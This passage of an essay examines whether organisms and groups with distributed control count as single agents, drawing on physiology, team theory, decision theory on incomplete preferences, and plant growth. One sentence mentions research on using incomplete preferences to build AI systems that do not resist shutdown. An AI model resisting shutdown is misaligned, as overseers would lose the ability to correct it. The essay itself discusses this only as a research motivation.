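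The brain as a whole is a better candidate. Gallardo and colleagues (2025) describe the central nervous system as actively orchestrating glucose regulation by influencing the release of insulin and glucagon, the sensitivity of the body's tissues to insulin, and how those tissues use glucose. The brain does this in ordinary conditions as well as in emergencies. University of Michigan researchers, whose work Sen describes in *Brain neurons are responsible for day-to-day control of blood sugar*, found that one group of neurons in the hypothalamus helps maintain glucose levels from day to day, especially during short fasts such as the first hours of sleep.

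Bich and Bechtel reply that the brain isn't one controller, because much of it consists of distinct clusters. Those in the hypothalamus mostly collect their own information and perform their own functions. Signals between them let each respond to the others' activity, but no cluster directs all the others. This seems right about the hypothalamus, and it is enough to show that no single known part oversees glucose regulation. But the brain as a whole could still orchestrate that regulation without any one part being in charge.

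The loops are weaker evidence for heterarchy than they first appear, because a hierarchy can also contain loops. Leptin from fat changes what the hypothalamus does, and the hypothalamus changes how much an animal eats and so how much fat it has. Similarly, a general's orders change what happens at the front, and reports from the front change the general's orders, but the front doesn't command the general. To rule out a hierarchy, one has to distinguish reports from commands. Under Bich and Bechtel's definitions this is difficult, because a controller measures something by letting it reset one of the controller's flexible parts, and commands a mechanism by resetting one of the mechanism's flexible parts. The better evidence is that several controllers keep working without instructions from the others.

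Someone sets the target temperature on a thermostat, but Bich, Mossio and Soto (2020) point out in *Glycemia Regulation* that nobody sets a mammal's normal range of glucose, and that it is debatable whether any part of the body contains a record of it. The range may simply be where all these processes balance. If so, the body can behave as though it had a goal that none of its parts specifies.

### Independent controllers are not enough

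Bich and Bechtel argue that control in a body has to be integrated. They write that having each controller make its own contribution separately "will not suffice." Some processes need the same structure in different ways and can't run at the same time. Others have to happen in the right order, as when digestion starts shortly before food arrives. All of them draw on one limited supply of energy, so a controller that responded perfectly to its own measurement could still ruin the whole.

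Some cyanobacteria, which live by photosynthesis, coordinate conflicting processes without a supervisor. Photosynthesis releases oxygen, which damages the enzyme these bacteria need to take nitrogen from the air. Certain species avoid the problem by photosynthesizing by day and taking in nitrogen by night, using an internal clock made of a few proteins. In one species, the clock raises the activity of about 170 genes at a particular time of day, and it keeps running for at least two weeks in constant light. Despite this wide reach, the clock does not control the whole cell, because other mechanisms reset it and separate ones adjust the cell's genes to nutrients and toxins.

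The clock integrates by acting on many processes at once. In the lactose genes of *E. coli*, two controllers instead act on one process, which combines their effects. A controller can also have several sensors. The one that steers *E. coli* as it swims responds to various nutrients and poisons and to the cell's own energy supply. Many controllers can also exchange signals. A medicinal leech swims and crawls in a coordinated way because clusters of neurons along its body, each of which affects movement, signal to one another. Of these cases, the leech is most like a clover because both have repeated, connected units.

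Arnellos and Moreno would answer that only nervous tissue coordinates the leech's movement, and that its clusters together form a regulatory centre with no single location. The glucose example doesn't refute them. Hormones do much of the regulating inside the body, but neurons take over when the animal has to go and find food. Mammals even have something like the modest top controller. The basal ganglia, a group of clusters deep in the brain, let rival courses of action compete and suppress all but the winner. On Bich and Bechtel's view, they are one more component in the network. They could be seen as selecting the winner without determining which actions compete or on what terms. But they would still be specialists in settling conflicts, which is close to what Arnellos and Moreno say a body needs.

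The glucose case is strong evidence that no single part has to direct everything, but much weaker evidence that a system can do without a subsystem that specialises in integration.

### Why the controllers seldom clash

Bich and Bechtel say that serious conflicts among an organism's many controllers are rare, even with no overall controller to resolve them, and that natural selection may explain why. Organisms in which a new controller interferes with older ones tend to leave fewer offspring, so the controllers that remain are the ones that happened to work well with those already there.

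This is plausible, but selection can make two mechanisms fit together without either affecting the other, as with the severed pieces of clover. A history of selection is therefore a reason to expect harmony whether the parts belong to one agent or many. Bich and Bechtel do say that selection also leaves room for active coordination.

Bich and Bechtel also limit the explanation to the environments in which the controllers evolved, and they expect conflicts to surface in new ones. People who work at night, for example, eat when their internal clocks have prepared the body for sleep, and in laboratory studies such schedules tend to raise blood glucose after meals. Each controller works as it always did, but the times of light, food and sleep no longer match. Selection may eventually restore the fit if a population contains variants that cope better, but this takes generations, so it doesn't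 help people who work nights now.

Active coordination can work faster, because it responds to the actual state of the other parts. One could therefore test how a body keeps its parts working together by putting it in conditions its ancestors never met. Parts that merely fit one another should start to interfere, while parts that exchange the right information should be able to adjust, at least if the new conditions affect something they measure.

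A new company or artificial cell has no ancestors whose failures removed incompatible parts. In an artificial cell, researchers have to find the clashes and add controllers to deal with them. Design, testing or learning can take the place of natural selection. But without any such substitute, the fact that organisms work well without a supervisor is no reason to expect the same of the new system.

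### Parts with different interests

Natural selection doesn't always favour cooperation among an organism's parts, because what benefits one part can harm the rest. Such cooperation is central to the account of agency in Samir Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). Okasha, a philosopher of biology, argued that biologists can treat an organism as an agent only so far as it has "unity of purpose", meaning that its evolved traits all contribute to one overall goal. A hare's long legs and sharp hearing do different things, but both help it to survive and reproduce. If its legs had evolved to serve one end and its ears a conflicting one, biologists couldn't attribute a single overall goal to the hare.

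The genes inside an organism are a test case for this. In most animals, each parent has two copies of a gene and passes on one at random, so a given copy has a half chance of reaching each of the offspring. A gene therefore usually spreads by helping its carrier reproduce, and roughly the same things help all the genes spread. Some genes break the rule of random inheritance. Suppose one gets into 90 per cent of its carriers' offspring but reduces the number of those offspring by a fraction s. While it is rare, it spreads as long as 0.9 × (1 − s) is greater than 0.5, which means s must be below about 0.44, so the gene could become more common even if it reduced its carriers' offspring by two fifths.

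Some house mice carry a stretch of chromosome called the *t* haplotype. Males with one copy often pass it to 90 per cent or more of their offspring, but many mice with two copies die before birth or, if male, are sterile. On Okasha's criterion, a mouse with the *t* haplotype is less unified than one without it. It is still mostly unified, since nearly all its other genes benefit from its survival, and genes elsewhere that suppress this advantage in transmission tend to spread.

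During pregnancy, the placenta, which is mainly the foetus's tissue, releases hormones into the mother's blood that make her less responsive to insulin, and her pancreas releases more insulin in response. The biologist David Haig argued in the 1990s that this is a conflict, because the foetus gains from taking more glucose than is best for the mother, who also has her own health and later children at stake. Several controllers act on one variable, blood glucose, and exchange plenty of signals, which is all that a heterarchy requires. But if Haig is right, they are pushing glucose in different directions. Controllers that influence each other can therefore keep a variable stable for some time without a common purpose, because their opposing effects balance.

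Unity of purpose isn't sufficient for agency either. Two severed pieces of clover have the same genes, apart from new mutations, and so the same evolutionary interests, but they can't do anything together. Okasha's condition that the parts serve the same end seems to complement Bich and Bechtel's condition that they adjust to one another in serving it.

### From a unified body to a unified agent

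Regulation of blood glucose happens inside the body, whereas an agent acts on its surroundings. In *What Is Agency?* (2024), Louis Virenque and Matteo Mossio count an organism as an agent when it controls its interactions with its environment, and adapts its organisation and behaviour, so as to keep itself in existence. Insulin release alone wouldn't meet this condition, but a hungry animal's search for food would. In mammals the two are closely connected, because the network that controls glucose also affects hunger and wakefulness. This connection supports the case for a single agent more than steady glucose does.

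Bich (2024), in *Integrating Multicellular Systems*, says that a unified agent needs an integrated body, but that an integrated body need not be a unified agent, because its parts might act rather than the whole. Following Arnellos and Moreno, he mentions some highly modular plants as a possible example. So Bich, one of the main defenders of heterarchy, doesn't claim that distributed control always produces one agent. A clover could share water and sugar among all its parts and still be a colony of small foragers rather than a single agent.

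Gunnar Babcock and Daniel McShea argue that a thing's agency depends on how much of the control over its behaviour is internal. A leaf blowing across a lawn has almost no agency, since the wind determines where it goes, while a rabbit crossing the same lawn has a good deal. This standard doesn't require a central controller, because control can be internal without being in any particular place. Whether control counts as internal also depends on where the boundary is drawn. When one clover tip changes its growth in response to a signal from another, the control is outside the tip but inside the plant. The more a tip depends on such signals, the less it qualifies as an agent and the more the plant does.

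Bich's own proposal is that being an individual is a matter of degree, and that the degree depends on how far control reaches. Short-range control passes between single cells. Medium-range control acts on whole groups of neighbouring cells, often through the material that surrounds them. Long-range control connects distant parts, as blood vessels and nerves do. (He has in mind the kind of connection rather than a distance in millimetres.)

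Bich compares animals with biofilms, which are layers of bacteria embedded in a slimy matrix of their own making. The bacteria release signal molecules and respond to the concentration around them, so their behaviour depends on how many neighbours they have. The matrix also controls them. It blocks the flagella they swim with, which leads them to make more matrix, and the new matrix stops others nearby from swimming. But these effects remain regional. A biofilm's rough channels for water and nutrients can't carry signals to every part the way an animal's circulation can. He concludes that biofilms are individuals, but weaker ones than animals.

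Bich doesn't rank plants, but their vessels carry chemical signals over long distances, so by this measure a connected clover should rank above a biofilm. He acknowledges that range can't be the only thing that counts, and suggests that precision may also matter. A signal that has the same crude effect on every part integrates a system less than one that reaches particular parts and affects them differently. Being more of an individual also doesn't necessarily make something more of an agent.

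If agency comes in degrees, agents are hard to count. A clover whose parts depend on one another a little might be slightly one agent and largely forty. One could report how strongly each part affects the others instead of counting agents. That wouldn't satisfy anyone who needs a count, but it might describe the plant more accurately.

### Does calling it an agent explain anything?

Some biologists think the whole discussion is a mistake. James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne argued in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology* in 2025 that biological agency is "a concept without a research program". They criticize the view that organisms have a capacity for goal-directed activity that neither their mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They find this view theoretically unsound and see no evidence that it has improved experimental research. They think feedback mechanisms that evolved by natural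 selection and operate at many scales explain the same phenomena better.

The glucose example makes their complaint easy to understand. Once a physiologist has described the beta cells, the alpha cells, the liver and the hypothalamus, it isn't obvious what she learns by adding that the animal is an agent. Some of the language in this literature also gives grounds for the objection. Bechtel and Bich say that even a single enzyme makes a decision when a molecule binding to one site changes the reaction rate at another. They define deciding as measuring something and selecting a response according to a norm, and they take the enzyme's structure to embody the norm. But if an enzyme decides, saying that an animal decides tells us very little about the animal.

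The sceptics' arguments weaken the case for heterarchy itself less. Bich and Bechtel use mechanisms to explain control and selection to explain why those mechanisms work together, which is the kind of explanation DiFrisco and Gawne prefer. One could accept their whole account of glucose regulation without using the word "agent".

Fermín Fulda's *Natural Agency* (2017) provides material for a reply to their paper, which it predates. Fulda argued that bacteria can be agents without having thoughts, because agency is a relation between an organism and its surroundings. An agent pursues a goal by responding to what its circumstances offer or prevent, and when those circumstances change, it can often reach the same goal in another way. A full list of mechanisms describes each way separately, but it can omit the fact that they all serve the same goal. That fact helps predict what will happen when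 one of them fails.

A sceptic can say that a good enough model of the mechanisms would predict this too. That is probably true for glucose, which physiologists understand well. For an organism whose mechanisms are mostly unknown, assuming it has a goal could still suggest useful experiments, such as blocking one route to a resource and checking whether the organism takes another. The word "agent" would then be justified as a guide to research, though its strongest defenders want more than that. Disagreement about how many agents there are in a clover would also be partly about how to use the word. Whether shading one tip changes what the other tips do is an empirical question that sceptics have as much reason as anyone to investigate.

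## What mathematics says about separate parts acting as one

Bich and Bechtel argue that bodies cope without any part in charge, but their argument leaves open how well a set of separate controllers could ever cope compared with one controller that had all the information. Economists took up that question for firms in the 1950s, because a firm's sales staff know what customers want, its factory staff know what they can make, and neither group has time to tell the other everything.

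The theory of teams, which Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner (1958), in *Economic Theory of Teams*, helped to found, deals with groups whose members all want the same result but have different information. Two ambulance crews in one town are a team in this sense. Both want every patient reached quickly, and each sees only its own streets. (Replicas, computers that run the same program so that a service survives failures, are a team too, with the added difficulty that some members may break down.)

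In a team problem, nobody fully knows the state of the world, x. Each member i observes some part of it, yᵢ, and has a rule, αᵢ, that turns this observation into an action. A single payoff, ω, depends on the state and on everyone's actions together. The problem is to choose all the rules in advance to maximize the expected payoff, E[ω(α₁(y₁), …, αₙ(yₙ), x)]. A set of rules that does this is team-optimal.

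A controller that received all the observations and chose all the actions could always copy what the separate parts would have done, so it never does worse than they do. The loss from decentralisation is the amount by which it does better. If the loss is zero, the parts perform as well as the controller would.

### Two buds and one shoot

A hypothetical plant has a left bud and a right bud, each in the sun with probability 1/2, independently of the other. The payoff is 1 if exactly one bud grows and that bud is in the sun, and 0 otherwise. A controller that saw both buds could get a payoff of 1 whenever at least one was in the sun, which happens with probability 3/4. Its average payoff would therefore be 3/4, the most any arrangement can achieve.

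Suppose first that each bud senses only its own light. Growing in the shade never helps, because it earns nothing by itself and spoils the result if the other bud is growing in the sun. The only thing left to choose is how often to grow when in the sun. Let the left bud do so with probability p and the right bud with probability q. Their overall chances of growing are then p/2 and q/2, and the chance that exactly one grows is

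(p/2)(1 − q/2) + (q/2)(1 − p/2) = (p + q − pq)/2 = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)]/2.

This payoff is at most 1/2, and it equals 1/2 if either p or q is 1. The plant reaches this maximum if both buds grow whenever they are in the sun, or if only the left bud does and the right stays dormant for life. The loss from decentralisation is 1/4, and giving the buds different rules does not reduce it.

Now let each bud learn the other's light as well, but make both follow the same rule, with coin tosses that the other bud can't see. Half the time, just one bud is in the sun. It grows, the other doesn't, and the plant earns 1. A quarter of the time, both are in the shade and the plant earns nothing. In the remaining quarter, both are in the sun. Their situations are identical, so the rule gives them the same probability r of growing. The chance that exactly one grows is 2r(1 − r), which reaches its maximum of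 1/2 at r = 1/2. With that r, the plant earns 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 5/8 on average.

Finally, suppose the rule depends on position, so that the left bud grows if both are in the sun. The plant now also gets 1 in the quarter of cases where both are in the sun, which brings the total to 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. This removes the loss from decentralisation, though neither bud directs the other.

At 5/8, each bud already has all the information a controller would have, so more signals about the light can't help. To reach 3/4, the buds need some difference between them that determines which one should give way.

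The difference between the buds can be very slight. Suppose that only the right bud receives a signal. The left bud grows whenever it is in the sun, and the right bud grows when it is in the sun and the signal shows that the left one isn't. This arrangement also scores 3/4. A single one-way signal therefore works better than signals in both directions between identical buds, because it makes the buds different. Both buds can still follow the same programme, as long as it includes a condition about where the part sits or which signals reach it.

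Randomness can also break the tie, but each bud needs its own private coin. If both buds used one coin that both could see, they would respond to it identically, so when both were in the sun they would both grow or both stay dormant, and they would again earn only 1/2. With private coins, they can do better by signaling the results to each other and tossing again after every match. With up to k tosses they earn 3/4 − (1/4)(1/2)ᵏ, which is 5/8 for one toss and 23/32 for three.

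That takes time, and a plant or a firm may have to act before the exchange is over. Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, noted that economists usually assumed messages were exchanged until everyone had enough information for the best decision. They used team theory to study how efficiently "price" and "demand" messages carry information, including when the members have to decide before the exchange ends. For the buds, the loss from stopping early is 1/8 after one toss and only 1/32 after three.

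Buds can also get stuck with the fair-coin rule. If the right bud tosses a fair coin whenever both are in the sun, the left bud succeeds half the time whether it grows or not, so it gains nothing by changing its own rule, and the same is true of the right bud. Team theorists call such rules person-by-person optimal, meaning that no member can improve the result by changing its own rule while the others keep theirs. Team-optimal rules always have this property, but so do some worse rules, including this one. Getting from 5/8 to 3/4 requires both buds to change together. In a plant, one mutation can change every bud's programme at once, so evolution might improve on the fair-coin rule where two independent decision-makers would be stuck, but only if a mutation happens to make the programme sensitive to position.

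### When an action is also a message

In the two-bud example, signalling and growing are separate. In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published an example in which signalling and acting are not separate, and it overturned an assumption about what good decentralised rules look like.

In a thought experiment, an upstream and a downstream canal keeper both want the water at its target level, but they can't speak to each other. The level starts off at random, typically about 5 units too high or too low. The upstream keeper reads it exactly and can change it, but incurs a penalty of 0.04 times the square of the change. The downstream keeper can change the level without penalty, but his gauge is typically wrong by about one unit. They also incur a penalty equal to the square of whatever error remains at the end.

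This problem is of the simplest kind that control theorists study, with effects that add up, penalties that are squares, and randomness that follows the bell curve. For a single controller that remembers everything, the best rule in such a problem is proportional, such as "correct four fifths of the measured error". It was natural to expect the same for two controllers.

Proportional rules do badly here. If the upstream keeper does nothing, the downstream keeper makes the best guess he can from a faulty gauge, and the average penalty is about 0.96. If the upstream keeper corrects the whole error himself, the average penalty is 0.04 × 25 = 1. No mixture of the two gets appreciably below 0.96. Witsenhausen instead had the upstream keeper push the level to exactly 5 units above the target if it is too high, and to exactly 5 below if it is too low. This adds an average penalty of about 0.40.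 The downstream keeper then has to tell only +5 from −5, which he can nearly always do with a gauge error of one unit. He can remove the whole deviation without further penalty, so the total stays at about 0.40, less than half the best that proportional rules can manage. Later researchers used finer steps to bring it down to about 0.17.

The upstream keeper passes information downstream by changing the water. This makes sharing a rule hard to separate from sharing information, because information passes from one part to another whenever the first alters the second's local conditions, even without a signal in the ordinary sense. A clover leaf that shades a neighbouring bud passes information to it this way, and cutting the stolon between them wouldn't stop that.

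Not every such effect is communication. The keepers' method works only because the downstream keeper's rule is designed to interpret the signal that the upstream keeper's rule produces. Shade that happens to fall on a bud affects it but isn't part of any joint plan.

### Good rules are hard to find

Witsenhausen's problem has only two decisions, and for decades nobody could find the best pair of rules for it. Daniel Bernstein, Robert Givan, Neil Immerman and Shlomo Zilberstein proved in 2002 that the difficulty is general. They studied how long it takes to compute the best joint plan when controllers act over a series of steps and each sees only part of the situation.

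If one controller sees the whole situation at every step, the computing time grows modestly with the size of the problem. With two controllers who each have a partial view, the problem is complete for a class called NEXP, which means that it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Computer scientists have proved that no method can solve every case of this problem quickly, whereas they only suspect this for many other hard problems, including the travelling-salesman problem.

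Planning for separate parts is hard partly because the number of possible plans grows so quickly. Suppose each of two parts sees one of two things between steps and picks one of two actions at each step. A full plan for one part has to name an action for every history it might have seen. Over two steps there are 3 such histories, so there are 8 possible plans per part and 64 pairs of plans. Over five steps there are 31 histories, more than two billion plans per part, and over four billion billion pairs. A single controller also has many histories to consider, but it can summarize them as a current estimate of the situation and plan from there. One part of a team also has to allow for what the other may have seen, and for what the other believes the first has seen.

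This result concerns worst cases and exact optima. Evolution doesn't compute optima, and a rule that gets most of the available payoff may be easy to find, as it is for the buds. Still, the result counts against assuming that a working decentralised system must work as well as it could.

People don't usually find the best rules either, even in a small problem. *Descriptive Aspects of Team Theory* reports a study in which sixty business and government executives recommended a design for the information system of an imaginary sugar plantation. One in ten chose the team-optimal design. Few did any calculations, and the rest relied on rules of thumb about whom to observe and whom to tell, which led to inefficient and sometimes mutually inconsistent recommendations.

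### Committees that nobody can exploit

The members of a team share one payoff by definition. The parts of a mouse with a *t* haplotype don't, and neither do the members of most committees. Whether parts with different goals can together behave like one agent is therefore a separate question. Having a procedure for deciding isn't enough, because majority votes on linked questions can leave a group contradicting itself even when each member is consistent.

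Economists and decision theorists often define an agent as something whose choices maximise a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a score. A common defence of this definition is that anything else can be exploited. For example, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will keep paying a penny to swap what they have for the option they prefer, until they run out of money.

In 2019 John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, pointed out a gap in this defence. A two-person committee choosing a pizza might change its order only if neither member objects. One member wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, while the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. The committee will swap plain cheese for either topping, and either topping for a pizza with both. But it won't swap pepperoni for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni.

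The committee has no preference between the two toppings, so it keeps the one it has. Decision theorists call such preferences incomplete. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would swap for free or if paid a penny. Still, no series of swaps can bring the committee back to its original topping with less money, because each swap it accepts leaves some member better off and none worse off.

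Wentworth then showed that the reverse holds. For any preferences over a finite set of options that contain no cycles, however many gaps they have, some committee with a unanimity rule has exactly those preferences. He suggested that markets work like this. Traders swap only when it suits them, and what the whole market will accept depends on how wealth is distributed among them. He also thought people might be committees in the same sense.

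If there were nothing more to consider, a system that never wastes its resources could still have several goals and no overall ranking of outcomes. It would count as one agent or several depending on whether an agent needs such a ranking.

### Contracts between the members

Wentworth changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argued that the members of such a committee have a reason to turn themselves into a single utility maximiser. They used a richer menu, with these utilities:

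| Pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David get a few offers to swap their current pizza for a randomly chosen one, and either can veto a swap. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. So they may get stuck with mushroom, although both like pepperoni better.

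The remedy is a contract, signed before the offers start, in which John gives up his veto on switching from mushroom to anchovy and David gives up his on switching from anchovy to pepperoni. This can help both. Suppose, using invented figures, that over 100 evenings John's concession turns 10 mushroom pizzas into anchovy and David's turns 10 anchovy pizzas into pepperoni. The number of anchovy pizzas stays the same, and 10 mushroom pizzas have in effect become pepperoni. Each man loses 10 points from his own concession and gains 20 from the other's, for a net gain of 10.

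If David's concession applied 25 times and John's only 10, David would be 5 points worse off and wouldn't sign. Wentworth and Lorell deal with this by adding a lottery to the contract, so that each concession takes effect with a probability chosen to keep the expected number of anchovy pizzas unchanged. They argue that the same method works whenever the committee can rank two options but can't compare a third with either. Once no such gaps remain, a single utility function describes the committee's preferences. They therefore conclude that a committee that wastes no opportunities becomes a single agent in the economist's sense.

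The paper acknowledges that its argument requires the members to agree about which offers are likely, the contract to bind them, and the bargaining not to break down. Oddly, the members also think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. The paper suggests that this would make sense if something else, such as a designer or evolution, set the preferences beforehand. Only this version could apply to a plant, because its tips can't sign a contract.

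Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who hopes to use incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down, objected in the discussion of *Why Not Subagents*. He thinks the fault lies in the veto rule, under which the committee considers only the present swap. Under his alternative, the Caprice Rule, the committee compares whole sequences of swaps and rejects a sequence if another available one ends at least as well for every member and better for at least one. It picks arbitrarily among the rest. A committee that knew it could go from mushroom to anchovy and on to pepperoni would take at least the first step, because both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom. It might then stop at anchovy, since it would still have no preference between anchovy and pepperoni.

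Thornley presents this as a dilemma. If the committee can see which offers are coming, the Caprice Rule keeps it from missing out, so it has nothing to gain from a contract. If it can't, it will sometimes miss out without knowing it, so it has no reason to change. Only a far-sighted designer of a short-sighted committee would have a reason to complete the committee's preferences.

Wentworth answered that a committee can plan ahead and still not know which offers it will get. Thornley replied that it can work with probabilities. Suppose that if the committee accepts anchovy, there is an even chance it will be able to swap it for pepperoni. Then the committee is choosing between keeping the mushroom pizza and taking a gamble, and it may have no preference between those either, in which case neither choice is a mistake. Another commenter objected that whoever keeps the mushroom pizza ends up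 either with something plainly worse than the gamble would have given or with something that can't be compared, and never with anything plainly better. Thornley responded that if this counted as a reason to gamble, the committee's preferences would form a cycle.

This last exchange is about how to define a dominated choice when some outcomes can't be compared, and no theorem will settle that. Sami Petersen's work supports Thornley on the narrower point. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Petersen proved that an agent with incomplete preferences can follow a rule much like Thornley's and never carry out a plan that it ranks below another available one, even under uncertainty. He also found that repeated choices won't gradually fill in the gaps in the agent's preferences if no new options appear, and that if new options do appear, there is a fixed limit to how far the gaps can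 be filled.

Petersen gives the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. It picks the hay arbitrarily, and could just as well have picked the water. Once it sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, and it may look as though it preferred hay all along.

So a system can avoid waste without a single scale of values, and Wentworth and Lorell's case that several goals must merge into one is weaker than they presented it. But the Caprice Rule requires something to compare whole sequences of swaps against every member's ranking, whereas a veto requires only each member's reaction to the current offer. This comparison is close to what Arnellos and Moreno expect a regulatory centre to do. The members could share the task, as officers do when they navigate a ship together, but they can't do it if each looks only at the next swap.

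### Agents made of agents

In these arguments the members are already agents, and the dispute is about what they form together. Jan Kulveit thinks the mathematics needed to state this question properly doesn't exist yet. His research group studies complex systems made up of people and AI systems (Filan 2024, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*). In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), an interview with the AI model Claude, Kulveit compares the subject today to the time before game theory, when generals, gamblers and moralists all knew something about conflict and cooperation but had no common language for it.

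He sets three requirements for a theory. First, it should use the same kind of mathematical object at every level, so that a company is the same type of thing as its employees. His example of a theory that fails this is one in which agents vote and the result is a contract, because a contract isn't an agent. Second, the theory should be rich enough to describe real situations, such as a conflict between levels or a whole that gains agency at the expense of its parts. Third, its objects should represent something like goals and beliefs.

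Team theory also fails by these standards. Its members have information and rules, but the team as a whole is only a list of rules and a payoff. Wentworth and Lorell's contract does better, since it combines utility maximisers into another utility maximiser. But once the contract is signed, there is no way to describe a quarrel between David and the committee, which is the kind of thing Kulveit wants to be able to express.

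Kulveit doesn't claim to know what distinguishes a real "superagent" from a group of agents that just spend time together. For now he uses Dennett's test, which is whether treating the collective as an agent helps to predict what it does. He adds that the whole needn't be more powerful than its parts. A university's tea appreciation society, for example, can be an agent made of students even though it has little power.

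Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, offer a theory that meets at least the demand for one type of object. They had neural networks in mind, but the mathematics is general. An agent is a probability distribution over a finite set of outcomes, with a high probability for the outcomes it favours. Its utility for an outcome o is log P(o), so it scores badly when something happens that it gave little weight to. To combine several agents into one, they multiply the probabilities together, each raised to the power of that agent's weight, and rescale so that the total is 1:

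P(o) = (1/Z) × P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ, where the weights β add up to 1.

Logarithmic pooling combines the probability distributions that represent individual agents into a single distribution. This distribution also represents an agent, which can join a larger pool. A member benefits from joining if its expected utility is higher when outcomes follow the pooled distribution than when they follow its own. If every member benefits, the group is strictly unanimous.

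Two agents might each give 90 per cent to the same outcome, while one gives 8 per cent to a second outcome and 2 per cent to a third, and the other does the reverse. With equal weights, the pool gives about 91.8 per cent to the outcome they both favour and 4.1 per cent to each of the others. Using natural logarithms, each agent's expected utility rises from about −0.375 to −0.360, because multiplying the probabilities reduces the share of outcomes that either agent rates low and shifts weight towards the one they agree on. Averaging the probabilities would give 90, 5 and 5 per cent, and each agent's expected utility would fall to about −0.417.

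Lee and colleagues prove that these features are general:

- With only two possible outcomes, two agents with different distributions can't both be at least as well off in a logarithmic pool with one of them better off, whatever positive weights they use.
- With three or more outcomes, and for any number of agents from two upwards, there are distributions and weights that make every agent strictly better off.
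- With linear pooling, which is plain weighted averaging, it is never possible for all to be at least as well off and one better off, however many outcomes there are.

With two outcomes, the pool always lies between the two agents' distributions. If both lean towards the same outcome, the one who leans further loses, because the pool gives its favourite less probability. If they lean opposite ways, both lose. Averaging leaves every member at least as well off only if the average is no more uncertain than any single member's distribution. But averaging different distributions always produces more uncertainty than the members have on average, so someone loses unless they all agreed already.

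When there are three or more options, some groups of agents can combine so that every member benefits. Lee and colleagues also prove that for any group size there are agents so incompatible that at least one of them loses under every choice of positive weights. If a pooled distribution can be split into members who all benefit, so can every distribution close enough to it, which means the property doesn't depend on exact numbers. An agent can gain from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses, which is at least a start on the conflicts between levels that Kulveit wants to describe.

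The results depend heavily on how utility is defined. By this definition, an agent does well when the outcomes it already thought likely become more likely, so the theory treats preferring something and expecting it as the same. That makes some sense for a language model, which developers train to give high probability to the text it will meet, but much less for a clover tip or a voter. Unanimity is also an odd test for a single agent, since a dieter may act as one even though their appetite is much worse off as part of the whole.

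### The members come first

All of these models begin with a list of members. The two-bud example has two members because the modeler chose to describe it that way. A modeler could also treat the same plant as a single agent choosing between two shoots, or as a team of ten thousand cells, and the best achievable payoff would still be 3/4. A loss of zero means that the parts do as well as one controller would, but it doesn't establish that they are one agent, because two well-coordinated agents with a common goal would also lose nothing.

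Working backwards from a system's behaviour doesn't reveal its members. Wentworth's result gives the smallest committee that would have a given set of preferences, so nine people with only two distinct points of view would be counted as a committee of two. Lee and colleagues prove that any probability distribution that gives every outcome some chance can be split into any number of distinct members from two upwards. The same behaviour can therefore be described as a pool of two, three or forty agents. Lee and colleagues note that these members need not match anything identifiable inside a real system.

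The rules in these models are also either given or already optimal. The models can't show whether evolution or a manager has found good rules in a particular case, or whether anything in a real clover corresponds to the payoff.

These mathematical results are more useful for working out what to look for in an experiment. If both buds are in the sun and each grows whenever it has light of its own, both will grow every time. If they exchange signals but nothing distinguishes them, exactly one will grow about half the time, and otherwise both or neither will. If position breaks the tie in favor of the left bud, only the left bud will grow every time. The same thing would happen if the right bud could never grow, so the experimenter should then shade the left bud and see whether the right one grows instead.

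## Experiments on plants

Real plants have many more than two buds because they keep making new ones throughout their lives. A rabbit is born with nearly all its organs and only has to enlarge them, but a plant keeps small groups of unspecialised, dividing cells, called meristems, at the tips of its shoots and roots. The meristem at a shoot tip adds one unit after another, each with a length of stem, a leaf, and a bud where the leaf joins the stem. Each bud has its own meristem, so any unit can start a branch, which can also branch. Oborny compares such a body to a construction toy because its pieces have a definite structure but can be put together in many ways.

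Some rules for this kind of growth determine how often units appear and die, and others determine where new ones go. The rules can be rigid, as in the ginger *Alpinia speciosa*, which branches underground in regular hexagons. They can also depend on local conditions. In poor soil, ground ivy (*Glechoma hederacea*) branches less and makes longer stolons, much as clover does in shade.

Rules like these can produce effective foraging without any contact between the parts. Suppose each root tip in rich soil becomes two every month, while a tip in poor soil does not branch. After five months, one tip in rich soil has become 32 and one in poor soil is still one, though nothing has compared the two soils.

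Oborny describes a more impressive experiment, in which Sergio Roiloa and Rubén Retuerto surrounded a wild strawberry with six equal patches of soil that differed in nutrients. At first the plant put most of its new units in the richest patch. It started to grow into the worse ones only when the richest was densely occupied and the second richest held many units. An overall controller that ranked the patches might fill them in much the same order, but so could growing tips that responded only to the nutrients left around them, because crowded units use up nutrients.

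### Rules without a programme

If-then rules can describe how a plant grows, but the plant does not store those rules as a computer stores software. A computer program is a list of instructions that exists apart from the machine, so one can read it without running it or copy it to another machine. No part of a clover contains the instruction "if shaded, lengthen the stem". Its DNA specifies proteins and influences when cells make them, and the stem lengthens through the combined action of light-sensitive pigments, hormones and stretching cell walls. Davis, de Souza Moraes and colleagues (2024), in *Toward uncovering an operating system in plant organs*, use computing as a guide to plants, but they write that plants "are not computers" and that nobody has yet uncovered the algorithms by which plant cells reach a joint decision.

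Simulations don't answer the objection. Programmers can simulate the growth of a white clover with lifelike accuracy, using a formal language that the biologist Aristid Lindenmayer invented. This doesn't show that the clover follows instructions, because astronomers can also compute the orbit of a planet, which follows none.

"Shared programme" can therefore mean only that parts with the same genes tend to respond alike to the same conditions. A part's response also depends on its age, position and past, so two clover tips in identical light may behave differently. Chemical marks on DNA can carry traces of earlier conditions into newly grown parts.

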